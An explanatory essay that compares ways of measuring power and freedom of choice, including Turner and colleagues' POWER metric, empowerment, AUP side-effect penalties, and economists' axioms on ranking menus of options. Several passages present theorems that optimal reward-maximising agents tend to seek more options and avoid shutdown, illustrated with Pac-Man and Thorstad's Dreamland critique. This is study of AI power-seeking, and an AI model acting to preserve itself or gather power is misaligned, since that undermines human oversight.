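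The can-collecting robot shows why POWER subtracts the present reward. When the robot earned a point for every step that began with a high battery, the optimal values were 10 from a high battery and 9 from a low one. Subtracting the present reward, 1 for the high battery and 0 for the low one, leaves 9 for both, which rescales to 1. In that simple model, the robot can stay in either battery state or move to the other in one step, so the two states have equal POWER for any distribution over reward functions that depend only on the battery state.

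Suppose an agent can choose any of n final outcomes at the next step and then keeps it forever. If the outcomes have rewards r₁ to rₙ, its best choice is the one with the largest reward, m. Its future rewards are then worth γm + γ²m + … = γm/(1 − γ), which rescaling turns into m. POWER is therefore the average size of the largest reward.

Let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The largest reward is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. It exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ, and adding up these probabilities over all x from 0 to 1 gives its average:

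E[m] = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

This also follows without calculus. On average, n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the largest point lies one gap below 1.

The transport menus follow directly:

| Menu | Plain count | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| {bus, bicycle} | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |
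| {train} | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |

All three measures give the same ranking, but the spacing differs. A traveller with no choice has zero empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, because a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average. Each further option adds less to POWER: the second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the hundredth about 0.0001. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of options doubles, however many there already are.

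This difference matters when an agent has to decide whether to gamble. Suppose one action leads to three options for certain, and another leads to either one option or a hundred, with equal probability. The gamble has higher average empowerment (3.32 bits against 1.58) but slightly lower average POWER (0.745 against 0.75).

If an action only adds options or only removes them, every attainable utility moves in the same direction, and AUP's average penalty is proportional to the size of the change in POWER. AUP also penalizes actions that change what an agent can do without changing its POWER. For example, replacing {bus} with {bicycle} leaves POWER at 1/2, but the average absolute change in attainable utility is 1/3.

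### Partial options and unknown ones

POWER can count a state as a fraction of an option. In one of Turner and colleagues' small diagrams, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. With γ at 0.9, the POWER of its starting state is 0.59, between the 1/2 of shutdown and the 2/3 of a free choice between two states, so the neighbouring state counts for a little under half an option.

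Pacing between two places adds nothing to the score if the agent could stay in either, because staying in the better one is always at least as good. The same is true of flipping a coin to choose between the bus and the bicycle. By contrast, the version of empowerment that scores whole paths kept rising as the agent paced around its locked room.

Order and timing do count, however. Two travellers, for example, each choose one of two places for the first night and one of two places for the rest of the trip. The first traveller can choose freely both times, but the second traveller's first choice also determines where they stay afterwards. Each has two possible locations at any time, so the endpoint version of empowerment gives both 1 bit. The first traveller has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has less, because the best place for the first night may lead to the worse place afterwards. Turner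 and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that POWER is the better measure, though they allow that scoring paths instead of endpoints might fix empowerment.

POWER is defined for an agent that always finds the best policy. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, so POWER counts winning as something the buyer can do. For less capable agents, Turner and colleagues suggest a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it scores 3/4, and an agent that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, even if nothing else in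 the world changes.

### Why more options tend to mean more POWER

The n/(n + 1) rule depends on uniform, independent rewards. Turner and colleagues proved a result for any distribution with bounded rewards by considering what happens when rewards are swapped between states.

Suppose one menu is {bus}, another is {bicycle, train}, and the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, the bus has the top reward and {bus} is the better menu. In the other four, {bicycle, train} is better. Swapping the rewards of the bus and the bicycle turns each order that favours {bus} into a different order that favours {bicycle, train}, so the larger menu must be better in at least as many orders as the smaller one.

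The general theorem uses the same pairing. Suppose the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, once the labels of some outcomes are swapped. Then at least as many rearrangements of any given distribution give the first state more POWER as give the second state more. Rearranging a symmetric distribution leaves it unchanged, so every rearrangement gives the same result, and the state with more options always has at least as much POWER.

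A similar theorem concerns agents' actions. It applies when a fork leads to two separate regions and one contains a relabelled copy of the other. Entering the larger region is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as entering the smaller one. When γ is close to one, the comparison depends on how many different places or cycles the agent could settle into, and shutdown offers only one. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, a video game, with its usual scoring removed. Moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of possible futures, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

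Having more POWER and being the best choice can still come apart. In another of Turner and colleagues' diagrams, one action keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4. The other gives up one of the three, for a POWER of 2/3, but is the more direct route to the remaining two. An agent with random goals prefers the direct route two times in three. (Whether any of this predicts the behaviour of real AI systems is a separate dispute. Tarsney, for instance, objects that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards.)

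All these proofs treat outcomes as interchangeable labels, which is why POWER behaves like a count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this in an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. With a thousand states and uniform rewards, Dreamland's POWER is about 0.999.

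Thorstad argues that either a designer can keep agents out of trouble by offering them a large enough Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, in which case we should not have counted them separately. The second seems right. But treating similar states alike means dropping the assumption that their rewards are independent, and that brings back the individuation problem, because somebody has to decide which states are similar. A bus with fifty free seats has a POWER of 50/51 if the state records the seat and the rewards are independent, and 1/2 if every seat on the bus is always worth the same.

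### The distribution is a weighting

POWER looks at first like a value-weighted measure, since it is an average of values. Yet it gives the brakeless car as much credit as the train. To see why, consider what an option adds to a menu. It changes the best available reward only under reward functions that rank it above everything already there, and it then adds the difference:

gain from adding x = E[max(0, r(x) − best reward already on the menu)].

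With independent, uniform rewards, the car is the best of {bus, bicycle, car} under a third of reward functions. When it is best, it beats the runner-up by 1/4 on average. It therefore adds 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, raising the average from 2/3 to 3/4. The train adds 1/12 for the same reason. The calculation doesn't use the commuters' values of 0.9 and 0. A third of the reward functions rank a car without brakes above a bus and a bicycle, and the average weights those functions the same as the others.

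The choice of distribution over reward functions determines how much each option counts. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a reward function that rewards only shutdown gives shutdown the highest possible POWER. Their theorems allow such a distribution and show only that rearranging it usually produces one that favours having more options.

At the other extreme from the symmetric distribution, we could put all the probability on the bus type's tastes. We could also mix the two, for example by giving the bus type's tastes a probability of 90% and the symmetric distribution 10%.

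| Menu | Symmetric | 90% bus type | Bus type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| {bus, bicycle} | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| {train} | 0.500 | 0.860 | 0.900 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 0.750 | 0.885 | 0.900 |

Adding the car to {bus, bicycle} is worth 0.083 in the first column, 0.008 in the second and nothing in the third. Unfortunately, the credit for ordinary choice disappears along with it. Adding the bicycle to {bus} is worth 0.167, then 0.017, then nothing. With a single reward function, only the value of the best option remains, and POWER measures how well off a traveller could be instead of how much choice the traveller has. (A distribution limited to reasonable preferences might avoid both extremes.)

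Like the crude sum of values, POWER fails Oberman's test, which requires a measure to register control rather than luck. The menu {train} scores 0.9 in the last column, although it offers no choice. A symmetric distribution cannot score {train} above {bus}, because it treats the outcomes alike, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish the train from the car.

AUP involves the same choice, since somebody has to pick the auxiliary reward functions. When Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replaced the compressed observations with a random combination of the pixels, the agent caused about as many side effects on the easy building task as a standard agent with no penalty. On that task, an arbitrary goal helped only if it tracked something about the patterns on the screen. Turner and colleagues had already suggested choosing goals deliberately, by training a robot to handle vases, clean and make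 widgets before giving it a more ambitious job, so that it would avoid interfering with any of those three tasks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposed giving each state a weight, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others.

Adding an option never lowers a menu's score, whichever distribution is used. The gain is an average of numbers that are never negative, because an agent that dislikes the new option can ignore it and do as well as before. The brakeless car's contribution can therefore be as low as zero, but not lower.

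This guarantee depends on the agent choosing perfectly. A traveller of the bus type who picked at random would get 0.5 on average from {bus, bicycle}, but only 0.33 once the car was added. Adding a bad option can therefore lower the version of POWER for less capable agents, but not the standard version, which assumes that the agent always chooses the best option.

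## Does a harmful option add to freedom?

Empowerment, like POWER with a symmetric distribution, counts the car without brakes as much as the train. Since 1990, economists and philosophers have argued about whether such an option should count at all, although they usually write about freedom of choice, which overlaps heavily with power. In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) discusses the economist Frank Knight, who thought it a misuse of words to say that people who cannot afford something lack the freedom to buy it, and preferred to say that they lack the power. Sen is concerned with what a person can actually do or be, and thinks it may not matter much which word we use for this, as long as we give it enough importance.

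### Three axioms and a count

The formal case for counting is the theorem that Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a review of the work that followed, gives its three axioms in roughly this form:

1. *Anonymity*: all menus with one option offer the same freedom. {bus}, {train} and {car without brakes} tie, because none of them offers a choice.
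2. *Strict monotonicity*: adding a second option to a menu with one option increases freedom, so {bus, bicycle} offers more than {bus}.
3. *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank against each other.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if one menu offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third.

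Two of the three axioms concern only very small menus, but together the three determine every comparison. For example, anonymity makes {bus} tie with {train}. Adding the bicycle to both preserves the tie, so {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, bicycle}. Anonymity also makes {bicycle} tie with {car}, and adding the train to both shows that {train, bicycle} ties with {train, car}. Therefore {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, car}. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

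By strict monotonicity, the larger menu {bus, bicycle} ranks above {bus}. Adding the train to both shows that {bus, bicycle, train} ranks above {bus, train}, and so above every other menu with two options. The same step works for larger menus, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting naive, so their theorem is as much a puzzle as a proposal. Anyone who thinks counting is absurd has to reject an axiom that looks reasonable. The two economists later moved away from plain counting in a 1998 paper, which Cote (2021) describes in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*. There they count only the options that some reasonable person would rank first.

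Foster weakened the axioms to test which one is responsible. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged but never reduce it, only one other ranking becomes possible, and in that ranking all menus tie. If we also weaken independence, so that adding an option to both menus can turn a lead into a tie, the only further possibilities are counts that stop at some maximum, such as 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. All these rankings still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom, and that it makes sense when we have no information to tell the options apart. But we often know something about people's preferences, and then supporters of anonymity have to explain why we should ignore that information.

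### The second car

Sen's objection to counting is the case of the second car with a defective gearbox, offered to a person who can already have a sound one much like it. In a passage that Gustafsson quotes, Sen observes that this person could not possibly do better than before. The person could therefore reasonably judge that their opportunities are no better, though no worse either. We can set out the argument as follows:

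1. An extra option improves a person's opportunities only if some reasonable preference ranks it above everything already on the menu.
2. No reasonable preference ranks the defective car above the sound one, which is still available.
3. Therefore the defective car does not improve the person's opportunities.

The defective car is a dominated option: every reasonable preference ranks it below something else on the same menu. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, give the example of going to work on one leg, which adds nothing for someone who can walk there normally. Gustafsson reports another example from Peter Jones and Robert Sugden. Guards used to lock a prisoner's cell at night. Under new regulations they leave it unlocked, but shoot anyone who goes out. The prisoner now has two options instead of one, so the plain count has doubled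 and empowerment has risen from 0 bits to 1.

The argument depends on whether a better option remains available, not on whether the extra option is harmful. Sen allows that the defective car may be quite good, and it would be a gain for somebody with no other transport. A harmful option can also be the best one available, as amputation is for a patient who would otherwise die of gangrene.

In the transport example, the car without brakes adds nothing to {bus, bicycle}. But the train dominates the bus and the bicycle too, so by the same reasoning they add nothing to {train}. A traveller who can choose among three vehicles then has no better opportunities than one who must take the train, which is harder to accept. (Gustafsson builds an impossibility theorem on menus with this structure.)

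The second car is a counterexample to strict monotonicity, since it adds a second option to a menu that had only one. But Foster's results show that weakening this axiom is not enough. If independence and anonymity still hold and the defective car adds nothing, then no option ever adds anything. Anyone who accepts Sen's argument must therefore also reject independence or anonymity. Independence is easy to reject, because adding the defective car does nothing for a person with a sound car but a great deal for a person with only a bicycle.

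Sen also attacked anonymity. Suppose you would choose to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. Somebody could order you to read it, or order you to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol, which you would never have picked. You have one option either way, but Sen thought it absurd to say that you are equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson replies that Sen must be using "freedom" in a wider sense, which includes living as one would choose to live. Cote gives a similar reply to Sen's example of being forced to walk home normally or to hop home on one leg, saying that the two cases differ in how voluntary the journey is. These replies seem right about power, because a person under orders to read *Cymbeline* cannot bring about anything else, even if they enjoy the play.

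### Which preferences are reasonable?

The second premise of Sen's argument depends on which preferences we count. A person's present preferences are a poor guide, because people adapt to what they can get. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education. Bob then comes to prefer farming. If only present preferences matter, the ban has not reduced his freedom.

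Many writers therefore ask what a reasonable person could prefer, but Costella points out that they have not agreed on what makes a preference reasonable. One proposal derives a person's reasonable preferences from their deeper values, but outsiders can rarely find out what those values are, and the person may not know their own ranking of the options. On a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, rationality never requires anyone to prefer one thing to another. If so, no option is dominated and Sen's argument never applies. Gustafsson answers that people who take this view cannot explain why the defective car seems to add nothing.

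The lack of a definition matters little for gearboxes and brakes, because nearly everyone agrees about them. It matters much more for dangerous sports, recreational drugs or unpopular religions. If officials decide which preferences are reasonable, a measure based on their decisions may show no loss of freedom when they ban something they consider worthless.

### Three kinds of harm

Sen's argument works best for options that harm the person who uses them, such as the car without brakes. A traveller with a bus and a bicycle neither gains nor loses from having the car as well, since they can leave it in the garage.

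Some options harm other people. A set of keys to the neighbours' houses would let a burglar do things that no other option allows. The keys are dominated only if we decide that wanting to steal is unreasonable, but that is a moral judgement about the burglar and doesn't change what the burglar can do. If we excluded the option for this reason, confiscating the keys would not reduce the burglar's freedom and so would seem to need no justification.

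Cote describes a related argument by Christian List and Laura Valentini, who think the concept of freedom should work as an alarm that prompts us to examine the reasons for any policy that restricts what people can do, even if those reasons turn out to be good. They object to definitions of freedom under which a justified restriction is not a restriction. If we left out the burglar's keys, taking them away would likewise not count as a restriction, and the concept would not prompt us to examine the reasons for it.

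An option to harm others can also matter when nobody uses it. Cote explains that, for the philosopher Philip Pettit, the slave of a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere at any time. If we gave the option to interfere no weight because a decent person would never choose it, we would miss the master's power over the slave. It is better to count such an option in full when measuring the holder's power, and to count its effect on the victims when measuring their power.

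Finally, an option can do harm merely by being available. A robber has a reason to threaten a cashier who can open the safe, but not one who can't. A bottle of whisky in the house can be a burden to someone trying to stop drinking. If a firm can withdraw from any agreement, others may refuse to sign one with it. Even an admirable option can be a burden. Gustafsson notes Sen's point that a new option may be morally obligatory and demand a great sacrifice. In all these cases, a person could reasonably prefer not to have the option.

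Foster gives an extreme case in which you decide what is on the menu but a mortal enemy picks from it. Your best choice is then the menu whose worst option is least bad, and extra options can only hurt you. Foster also reports Walter Bossert's objection that Pattanaik and Xu assume people completely control their choices, so a bad option can't come about by accident. That assumption clearly fails when there is a loaded gun in a house with small children.

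These cases are consistent with the principle that extra options never reduce freedom, because Gustafsson states it only for menus that keep all the earlier options, and here some are gone. The key lets the cashier open the safe but removes the option of finishing a shift without being worth threatening. We therefore need to recalculate the whole menu after a change, instead of adding one option to the old list.

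Cote proposes a measure that can do this for temptation. It discounts each option by the chance that the person would fail to carry it out despite intending to, much as empowerment discounts a train that the railway often cancels. Suppose a former drinker can spend the evening reading or walking, and reliably does whichever they intend. Each option counts for 1, so the total is 2. Now suppose that with whisky in the house they end up drinking six times in ten, whatever they intended. Reading and walking then count for 0.4 each and drinking counts for 1, so the total falls to 1.8, without anyone having to judge that drinking is bad. The result depends on the other options, however. If reading had been the only other option, the whisky would have raised the total from 1 to 1.4.

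For the burdensome duty, we can follow Sen's suggestion to include the alternatives in the description of what a person does. Someone who goes without food when they could eat is fasting, while someone who has no food is starving. Similarly, carrying on with your life when you could have rescued a stranger differs from carrying on when you could not. The new duty has therefore replaced the old option with a less comfortable one. But describing options this way has the serious drawback that every change to a menu changes every option on it, so no menu ever contains everything on another menu plus something more. Sen notes a similar effect on a standard axiom of consistent choice, which no longer rules anything out.

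### Saying no nine times

The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that even dominated options have value. As Gustafsson explains the view, agency is the ideal of affecting the world and determining facts about it. A person who chooses the best of ten options can also "say no nine times" and is responsible for each refusal, unlike a person who had only the best option to begin with.

Gustafsson replies with the example of an employer who, without any pressure, lets an employee keep their present salary or take any lower one. On Hurka's view, it is good in itself for the employee to have all these opportunities to refuse a pay cut, which is hard to believe. Hurka's defenders cannot dismiss these options as trivial, since a large pay cut would greatly affect the employee's life.

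Gustafsson adds a more general two-step argument, which can be applied to trains. First, a traveller who has one fast train gets a second that differs from it in no way anyone could reasonably care about. This adds nothing to the value of the traveller's freedom. Then the second train becomes slow and dirty. Making an option worse cannot increase the value of that freedom either, so having a bad train as well as a good one is no more valuable than having the good one alone. Hurka could reject the first step, because the traveller can already refuse the second train when it is identical. But it is even harder to see why refusing an identical train would be valuable.

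Hurka's view is much more attractive when the rejected option has some value. An official who refuses a bribe shows honesty in a way that an official who was never offered one cannot. Costella, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, argues that choosing lets people express what they care about, and that this requires alternatives they can reject. But Costella assumes that an extra option helps only if it differs meaningfully from those already available. Sen's example of fasting also fits this pattern, because a person who fasts must have the option of eating, and poisoned food would not be enough.

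The bribe brings money and the meal satisfies hunger, so neither is a dominated option. These examples are good evidence that an option can be valuable to someone who rejects it, but they give little support to counting the defective car.

### Measuring without judging

Ian Carter, Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer oppose weighting for a different reason. They think that how free someone is does not depend on how good their options are. Cote explains that philosophers who leave out quality often want to be able to justify restrictions to the people affected without relying on contentious moral judgements. Carter's measure is roughly the share of actions a person can perform, out of those they can perform and those they are prevented from performing, with allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the only actions are taking the bus, cycling and driving a car without brakes. If the city bans the car,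 the share falls from three thirds to two thirds. Carter would say that the ban reduces freedom, but could also say that the city is right to impose it.

This has a clear advantage in political arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a religion is worthless can still agree that banning it leaves its followers less free. The drawback is that it ignores how important each freedom is. Cote points out that countries that protect important freedoms seem, other things equal, to protect freedom more. A ban on worship rules out many separate acts, so a count might show a large loss, but a ban on some trivial activity could rule out just as many and get the same score.

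### When tastes change

In 1979, the economist David Kreps gave another reason to keep unwanted options. Foster illustrates it with Jill, a graduate who might turn out to prefer teaching to civil engineering, or the reverse. If Jill knew which she would prefer, the other option wouldn't help her get what she wanted. Because she doesn't know, having both is better than having either alone.

Suppose the traveller must pick a menu today and will find out tomorrow whether they are the bus type or the bicycle type. The menu {bus} is worth 0.5 on average, and {bus, bicycle} is worth 0.6 because the traveller can take whichever suits them. Adding the car without brakes leaves the value at 0.6, since neither type would use it. But if there is a one in a hundred chance that the traveller will be asked to film a crash tomorrow, the car adds 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, because in that case it would be worth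 1 and the bus and bicycle still 0.6 at best.

Flexibility affects the second premise of Sen's argument, not the first, because we have to include preferences the person may have later as well as those they have now. An option that looks dominated today may not be, given those later preferences. But the gain from having that option depends on how likely the person is to want it and how much better it would then be than the alternatives. For the second car with a bad gearbox, both are close to zero.

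Valuing menus for their flexibility can amount to counting options if we know nothing about future tastes. Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible set of preferences a probability and averaging the value of a menu's best option across them. Foster notes that when every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, this method can rank menus the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count. For the same reason, POWER behaves like a count when its distribution is symmetric. A count therefore suits a planner who has no idea what people will want, but one who knows that hardly anyone will want a car without brakes has a reason to give that option less weight.

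### Amount and value

Perhaps both sides are right because they are measuring different things. A dominated option might increase the *amount* of a person's freedom without increasing its *value*. Gustafsson allows that the amount may rise in some trivial sense. In 1987, Sen separated the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to that person's well-being and its relevance to the good of society. Cote argues that the quality of options affects only the value of freedom. On this account, the prisoner in the unlocked cell has gained a little freedom that isn't worth having.

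This removes most of the conflict between Sen and Carter over the second car. Carter can count it as an additional option, and Sen can still say that it doesn't improve the person's opportunities. Hurka still disagrees, because he claims that the value rises too.

The problem is harder for anyone who thinks freedom is valuable in itself, as well as for what it helps people get. Cote accepts that if freedom is valuable in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal. So if a defective car adds to someone's freedom, it should also make that freedom at least slightly more valuable. To deny this, we would have to say that having worthwhile choices is valuable in itself, and that the amount of freedom is not.

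Cote's own account goes some way in that direction. It ties the value of an option to whether having it makes a person responsible for what they do instead. People would excuse you for telling a white lie to avoid a broken arm, but not for committing murder to avoid one. An option as bad as accepting a broken arm therefore makes you responsible in some situations and not in others, so Cote gives it a low value instead of none. This conclusion is more moderate than Sen's, and it suggests that separating amount from value does not settle how much a bad option is worth.

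The amount of freedom depends partly on judgements about what matters. To count options, we have to decide which differences make two options distinct, as in the example of the bus with fifty free seats. Cote argues that we can do this with purely descriptive facts, such as how likely people are to be indifferent between two options. But if we use that test, the measure depends on people's preferences, even though we never ask which option is better.

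In practice, people still have to choose which of the two to measure. The unlocked cell is worth nothing to a prisoner who wants to stay alive, so a prison reformer should not record it as an improvement. The prison governor should count it, because the governor has to plan for everything the prisoners could do, including a desperate attempt to run past the guards.

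## Which ways of weighting options by value have been proposed?

Anyone who agrees with the prison reformer still has to decide how much each option should count. Economists have proposed at least five formulas, which give the transport menus these scores:

| Menu | Sum of values | Best option only | Reasonable favourites | Average best | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
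| {bus, bicycle} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| {train} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. All five formulas give the car no credit, but they differ widely on the bicycle and the train.

### Adding up the values

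The simplest scheme gives each option x a weight w(x) and adds up the weights of everything on the menu M:

score(M) = Σ w(x).

A plain count is the special case where every weight is 1. In the table, an option's weight is its average worth to the two types.

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996), in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, gave an argument for adding up the weights of options. They imagined a society in which options are scarce, so that putting one on my menu may mean taking it off yours. As Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik explain in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001), they assumed that the same ranking of menus applies to everybody, that a menu offers more freedom than another if it contains everything on it and something else, and that reshuffling options among people can never make everyone freer. They proved that, for any ranking that meets these conditions, there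 are weights whose sums rank the menus the same way.

The condition about reshuffling is doubtful. Suppose one traveller has a bus and a very similar tram, and another has a bicycle and a very similar scooter. If they exchange the tram for the scooter, each has two different kinds of transport, and both seem to have gained. A sum of weights misses this gain because each option's weight stays the same whatever else is on the menu. If each vehicle has a weight of 0.5 in the sum, both travellers score 1.0 before and after the exchange. The condition about larger menus is also a problem because it makes every weight positive, so even the car without brakes would need a positive weight.

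We could instead give the car a negative weight. At −0.3, the menu {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} scores 0.7, so taking the car away would increase the traveller's freedom, even though the traveller could leave it in the garage. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, consider it uncontroversial that extra options never reduce freedom. A fixed negative weight also cannot reflect how the harm from the former drinker's whisky depends on the other options, though it may look better for the whisky than for the car.

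Sums also let several worse options outscore one better option. A choice of bus or bicycle scores 1.0 and the train only 0.9, and eleven options worth 0.1 each would also beat the train. The ranking depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we subtract 0.2 from every value, nobody's preferences change, but {bus, bicycle} now scores 0.6, which is below {train} at 0.7.

### Keeping only the best option

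Quantity stops mattering if the score is the value of the best option on the menu:

score(M) = max v(x).

Economists call this indirect utility, and Ferreira's *Freedom counts* describes it as standard practice. In the table, v(x) is again the average worth to the two types, as if someone had to choose the vehicle before knowing who would travel.

No number of mediocre options can now outscore a train, and moving the zero point of the value scale leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding the bicycle to {bus} doesn't raise the score, and cutting any menu down to its best option doesn't lower it, so the score doesn't measure how much choice a menu offers.

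Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, illustrates why this matters with a law that forbids criticism of the government only to an identifiable group of citizens who would never criticise it. They lose nothing by this formula, yet most people would consider the law a serious restriction. An economist could reply that the law sets a dangerous precedent. Sher answers that it would still be wrong if an unpopular government passed it and the backlash made further restrictions less likely. Most people would also care whether they made their own choices or a benevolent planner who knew their preferences perfectly made every choice for them.

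### Counting the reasonable favourites

Another approach counts only the options that somebody might sensibly want. In *Evaluating choice*, Jones and Sugden (1982) called an option significant if a reasonable person in the agent's position might prefer it to every other option on the menu. In their view, adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

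Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, turned a similar idea into a count:

score(M) = the number of options in M that at least one reasonable preference ranks first, alone or in a tie.

If the only reasonable preferences are those of the two types of traveller, the bus and the bicycle count and the car does not. The formula uses only rankings, so we don't have to assign numbers to anyone's preferences.

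But adding the train to {bus, bicycle} cuts the score from 2 to 1, because both types now rank the train first and the bus and the bicycle no longer count. This violates the principle that extra options never reduce freedom. It also violates Jones and Sugden's principle, because the train is clearly significant.

Sugden has an argument that partly explains the drop. As Barberà and colleagues report it, a person may have to think hard about three options if none is obviously better than the others, but adding a fourth that clearly beats them all makes the choice easy. If freedom is valuable because making difficult choices develops a person's abilities, the larger menu may offer less of it. This is reasonable to measure, but it isn't power, because the person can still choose any of the original three options.

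The count also includes each option either fully or not at all, however few people want it. If it were reasonable to want to film a crash, the car would count for as much as the bus even if only one traveller in a thousand wanted to film one.

Pattanaik and Xu have another rule that deals with the train by comparing menus in pairs. We list each menu's reasonable favourites, cross out any that every reasonable preference ranks below something on the other menu, and count what remains. When we compare {bus, bicycle, train} with {bus, bicycle}, the larger menu starts with one favourite, the train, and the smaller menu starts with two, the bus and the bicycle. We cross out both the bus and the bicycle because every reasonable preference ranks them below the train, so the larger menu wins by 1 to 0.

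Unfortunately, such comparisons can go round in circles. Puppe and Xu found an example with six options that defeats a similar rule of their own, which combines two menus and counts how many of the favourites come from each. It defeats Pattanaik and Xu's rule too. In a transport version, some reasonable people would choose a scenic ferry or a riverside walk over the fast train, but nobody would choose the bus, the bicycle or the tram over it. Without the train, any of the other five could be somebody's favourite. The results are as follows:

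- {bus, bicycle, tram} beats {ferry, walk} by 3 to 2.
- {ferry, walk} beats {train} by 2 to 1.
- {train} beats {bus, bicycle, tram} by 1 to 0.

If the rule ranks menus in a cycle, a planner who always moved to the better menu would never stop. Puppe and Xu proved that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking of the options would pick out the same favourites on every menu as the many reasonable preferences do. The original transport example meets this condition, because the options can be ranked with the train first, the bus and bicycle tied, and the car last. But if one ranking is enough, there is little need to consider many reasonable preferences.

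### Averaging the best option over preferences

Arrow's method of averaging avoids both the circles and the all-or-nothing counting. If preference type i has probability pᵢ, the formula is

score(M) = Σ pᵢ × max vᵢ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is what option x is worth to type i. This is POWER with the distribution limited to reasonable preferences.

The best-option rule reverses these two steps, averaging over types before choosing, which gives {bus, bicycle} a score of 0.5 instead of 0.6. The 0.1 difference is the value of flexibility, and it disappears once a train is available because both types take the train.

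As with POWER, adding an option never lowers the score, and a rare taste changes it only slightly. This scheme has far fewer faults than the earlier ones, but it ranks being forced to take the train (0.9) above a free choice of bus or bicycle (0.6). Once the train is running, the planner could abolish the bus and the bicycle without lowering the score.

The formula also requires us to compare how strongly different people feel. Sher points out that these comparisons can produce unacceptable results when we use the scores to decide who should control what. For example, if Bob cares more than I do about what happens in my house, that does not justify giving him control of it.

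The score can also change when only people's tastes have changed, which is a problem. If the planner withdraws the bicycles and every traveller comes to share the bus type's tastes, the score of {bus} rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the same as {bus, bicycle} would get with these new tastes. Costella illustrated this problem with Bob, the would-be doctor. Using reasonable preferences avoids it, provided we can agree on which preferences are reasonable.

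#### Attributes instead of preferences

Sher describes a different-looking measure, based on work by Nehring and Puppe, that adds up the values of attributes instead of options. A menu gets credit for an attribute if at least one option has it, and gets the credit only once:

score(M) = Σ Λ(A), over every attribute A that some option in M has,

where Λ(A) is the value of being able to bring about A. A second bus identical to the first therefore adds nothing, unlike in a simple sum.

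For the transport example, suppose we choose the following values:

| Attribute | Value | Options that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | Bus, bicycle, train |
| Somebody else drives | 0.1 | Bus, train |
| Avoids traffic jams | 0.1 | Bicycle, train |
| Fast and safe | 0.3 | Train |

We can value speed and safety together and give no value to speed alone, so a car without brakes gets no value for being fast. Similarly, Sher gives more value to being able to oppose the government without being punished than to being able to oppose it and, separately, being able to avoid punishment.

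With these values, the menus score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the same as when we averaged over preferences. The scores match because an attribute works like a possible preference for that attribute alone. One option with the attribute satisfies the preference, and more options don't help. Conversely, we can break any preference into attributes such as "worth at least 0.4" and "worth at least 0.6". Nehring and Puppe proved that the two approaches produce the same scores for menus of sure outcomes, and Sher extended the result to menus of lotteries.

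The approaches still require different information. To average over preferences, we need to know what people are likely to want. To value attributes, we have to judge what people should be able to do, whether or not they will want to do it. Sher combines them:

score(M) = α × average best value + (1 − α) × value of the attributes,

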